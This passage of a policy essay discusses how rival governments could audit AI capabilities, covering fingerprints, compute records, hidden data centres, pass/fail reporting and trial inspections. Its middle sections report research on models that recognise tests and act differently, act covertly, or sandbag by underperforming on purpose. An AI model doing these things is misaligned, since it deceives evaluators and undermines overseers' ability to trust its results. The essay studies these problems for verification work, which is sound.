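Scher and colleagues also offer two ways to handle military sites, where even these methods may reveal too much. Inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automatic checks, or the host could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Switching them off reveals almost nothing about past work, but few armed forces would do it for long. Reducing physical access is more realistic, though it weakens the audit at the sites the rival is likely to suspect most.

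### Testing the right model

A host that wants to look weak could submit last year's model. Inspectors can guard against this with a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model's weights and changes if they do. If the fingerprint of the model they tested matches that of the model in use at the company's data centre, they know the two are the same.

But the company may have a stronger model that it isn't using, so inspectors also need the training records. If the logs show a training run ten times larger than the one that produced the model under test, inspectors can ask what came out of it. A reliable capability test therefore depends on compute accounting, even if the claim is only about a model's score.

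### Models that recognize a test

Auditors may test the right model and still get the wrong result if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use, and the leading models did far better than chance. The four open-source models in the study would pick out the test about 80 per cent of the time if shown one record of each kind.

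*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research on openly available models in which larger models were better at recognizing when they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. *SayDo*, a November 2026 study that put AI models in control of simulated robots, found no systematic effect on outcomes, although one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those in which it didn't. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing to pour might be the correct response, but poured after deciding that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

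Other experiments also gave conflicting results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but barely affected the answers of open models in another. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting the times they mention it probably understates how often they recognize tests.

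*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses models that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained not to act covertly. After the training, the models acted covertly less often but were also more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

Most of this research concerns safe behaviour rather than ability. The danger in a capability audit is that a model performs worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could even train a model to fail at anything that looks like a hacking test. Inspectors can make the tests resemble real work. They can also train the model further to bring out hidden skills, as the evaluators of GPT-4 wanted to do in 2023. Both methods require more access, and neither guarantees that the results show the model's full ability.

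A high score on a capability test is more convincing than a low one, because a model that fails may be incapable, badly prompted or holding back. This is a problem for an audit meant to reassure a rival, since the rival has to believe the low scores. MIRI says that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026.

### Sites nobody declared

Even a perfect test at a declared site provides no information about a data centre elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how large a secret site could be before others noticed it. They used data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the others but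 that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find a site equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, because it needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 uses coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their figure for satellites comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

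Progress in algorithms makes detection even harder. If the computation a project needs falls by a factor of three each year, then in a little over two years a project that needs 100,000 chips today would be too small for satellites to detect.

Hidden sites could undermine an otherwise good audit. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to fail. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95 per cent of the time but a secret data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the cheat will build the data centre, and better equipment at the declared sites won't help much.

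### A full report or a yes-or-no answer

Inspectors could publish everything they learned, or only whether the model stayed below an agreed limit. Baker and colleagues suggest reporting only a pass or fail as one way to protect secrets, because so little information leaves the secure computer. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, while a thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most a thousand bits, so nobody could use them to smuggle out the model.

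Even a single answer, such as "Yes, it can break into a power grid without help," would give a rival almost everything it wanted to know. A rival can also combine answers. If it can ask whether a score out of 100 is above any number it chooses, it can find the exact score in seven questions. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on which questions to allow and how many.

A yes-or-no answer also gives the rival no way to check the inspectors' reasoning. The rival can't tell whether the model narrowly passed, the host refused important requests or the tests were too easy. A full report would include that information but might also show the rival how to build a better model, which is why Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence in November.

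Inspectors could publish their testing methods, the number of tests, every request the host refused and a range for the score, while keeping the training methods and the test questions secret. Scher and colleagues propose sending reports to a small council of governments and protecting sensitive details, perhaps with a rule that nobody may pass information on without permission from its source. But the council would include the rival, so the reports would still have to leave out the most valuable secrets.

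### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the host has a hidden programme. If there is one, the auditors have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If there isn't, they have a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. These numbers are invented, but the rule for combining them, called Bayes' theorem, is standard:

belief after a clean result = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.755, or about 12 per cent

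The chance that a programme exists even though the auditors reported none is a fraction. The numerator is the chance that a programme exists and the auditors miss it. The denominator is that same chance plus the chance that there is no programme and the auditors correctly report none.

If half of any hidden work lies beyond the audit's reach, for example at undeclared sites, the chance of detection falls to 35 per cent. The same calculation then gives 0.195 / 0.86, so a clean result lowers the rival's belief only to about 23 per cent.

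| Audit | Chance of detection | Belief after a clean result | Belief after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can reach all hidden work | 70% | 12% | 86% |
| Can reach half | 35% | 23% | 75% |
| Can reach half, and never misses anything there | 50% | 18% | 81% |
| Can reach nine tenths | 63% | 14% | 84% |

Auditing more places helps more here than perfecting the audit at the places the auditors can already reach. Distrust of the auditors has a similar effect to limited reach. If the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the auditors would report a clean result whatever they found, the 12 per cent in the first row rises to about 16 per cent.

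The rival also has to estimate the detection rate, and the two sides may disagree about it. A government convinced that the host has a well-hidden programme will put the rate near zero, so a clean result will hardly change its belief.

### After a bad finding

An alarm in the example raises the rival's belief that there is a hidden programme to 86 per cent, but one alarm in seven is false. If a second, independent audit with the same error rates found nothing, the rival would still put the chance at about 65 per cent. A third audit that also found nothing would lower it to 37 per cent, which is above the rival's initial estimate of 30 per cent. An innocent host that has one false alarm could therefore end up worse off than if it had refused the audit.

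Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, then demand closer access. After that, they could require a temporary shutdown of some chips, or governments could impose limited penalties. Before an agreement, nobody has a right to demand the later steps, so the host and the visitors should agree in advance on any follow-up visits, including who makes them and how soon. Otherwise the host can leave the finding unexplained, or the rival can publicize its suspicion before anyone checks it.

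Finke expects the consequences of violating a treaty to include sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council and damage to a state's reputation. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so a referral would have little effect on them. In an audit before an agreement, the most likely penalty is that the other side walks away from the talks.

The time available to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the two countries keep acquiring computing power. The more they have, the sooner a country that cheats can reach the frontier, which leaves the other less time to react. An investigation that is fast enough in the first year of a pause could be too slow in the third.

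### Three kinds of trial

Governments could try parts of this design before committing to all of it. In a one-sided audit, the United States might let Chinese evaluators test one new American model for a week. This would take the least negotiation and could quickly address a specific fear, for example that the model can attack missile controls. But the evaluators would find a high score easier to believe than a low one, so the audit would alarm the rival if the model were powerful and might not reassure it if the model were weak.

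A reciprocal trial on older models would spread the risk. Each country could offer a model that the public had used for a year or more, so evaluators could compare their results with what people already knew about it. The countries could even start with models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so there would be no weights to steal. But success might not carry over to the newest models, which are probably better at recognizing tests. The older models' training records could also expose methods that the companies still use.

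In a joint test, the two countries would examine monitoring instruments, so neither would have to show the other a valuable model. One team could run a secret mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs on a small group of chips while the other tried to identify them from power use and data traffic. They would then check the guesses against the actual jobs and swap roles. This would produce measured error rates to replace the invented 70 and 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment, and Belfield includes trial inspections among the steps towards an international AI agency.

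The test's main weakness is that neither country would use its best method of defeating the equipment, because that would reveal a technique its spies might want later. Passing would therefore show only that the equipment had survived the attacks each side was willing to reveal. Neither government would learn from the test how advanced the other's models are, so a government worried about a particular laboratory would be just as worried afterwards.
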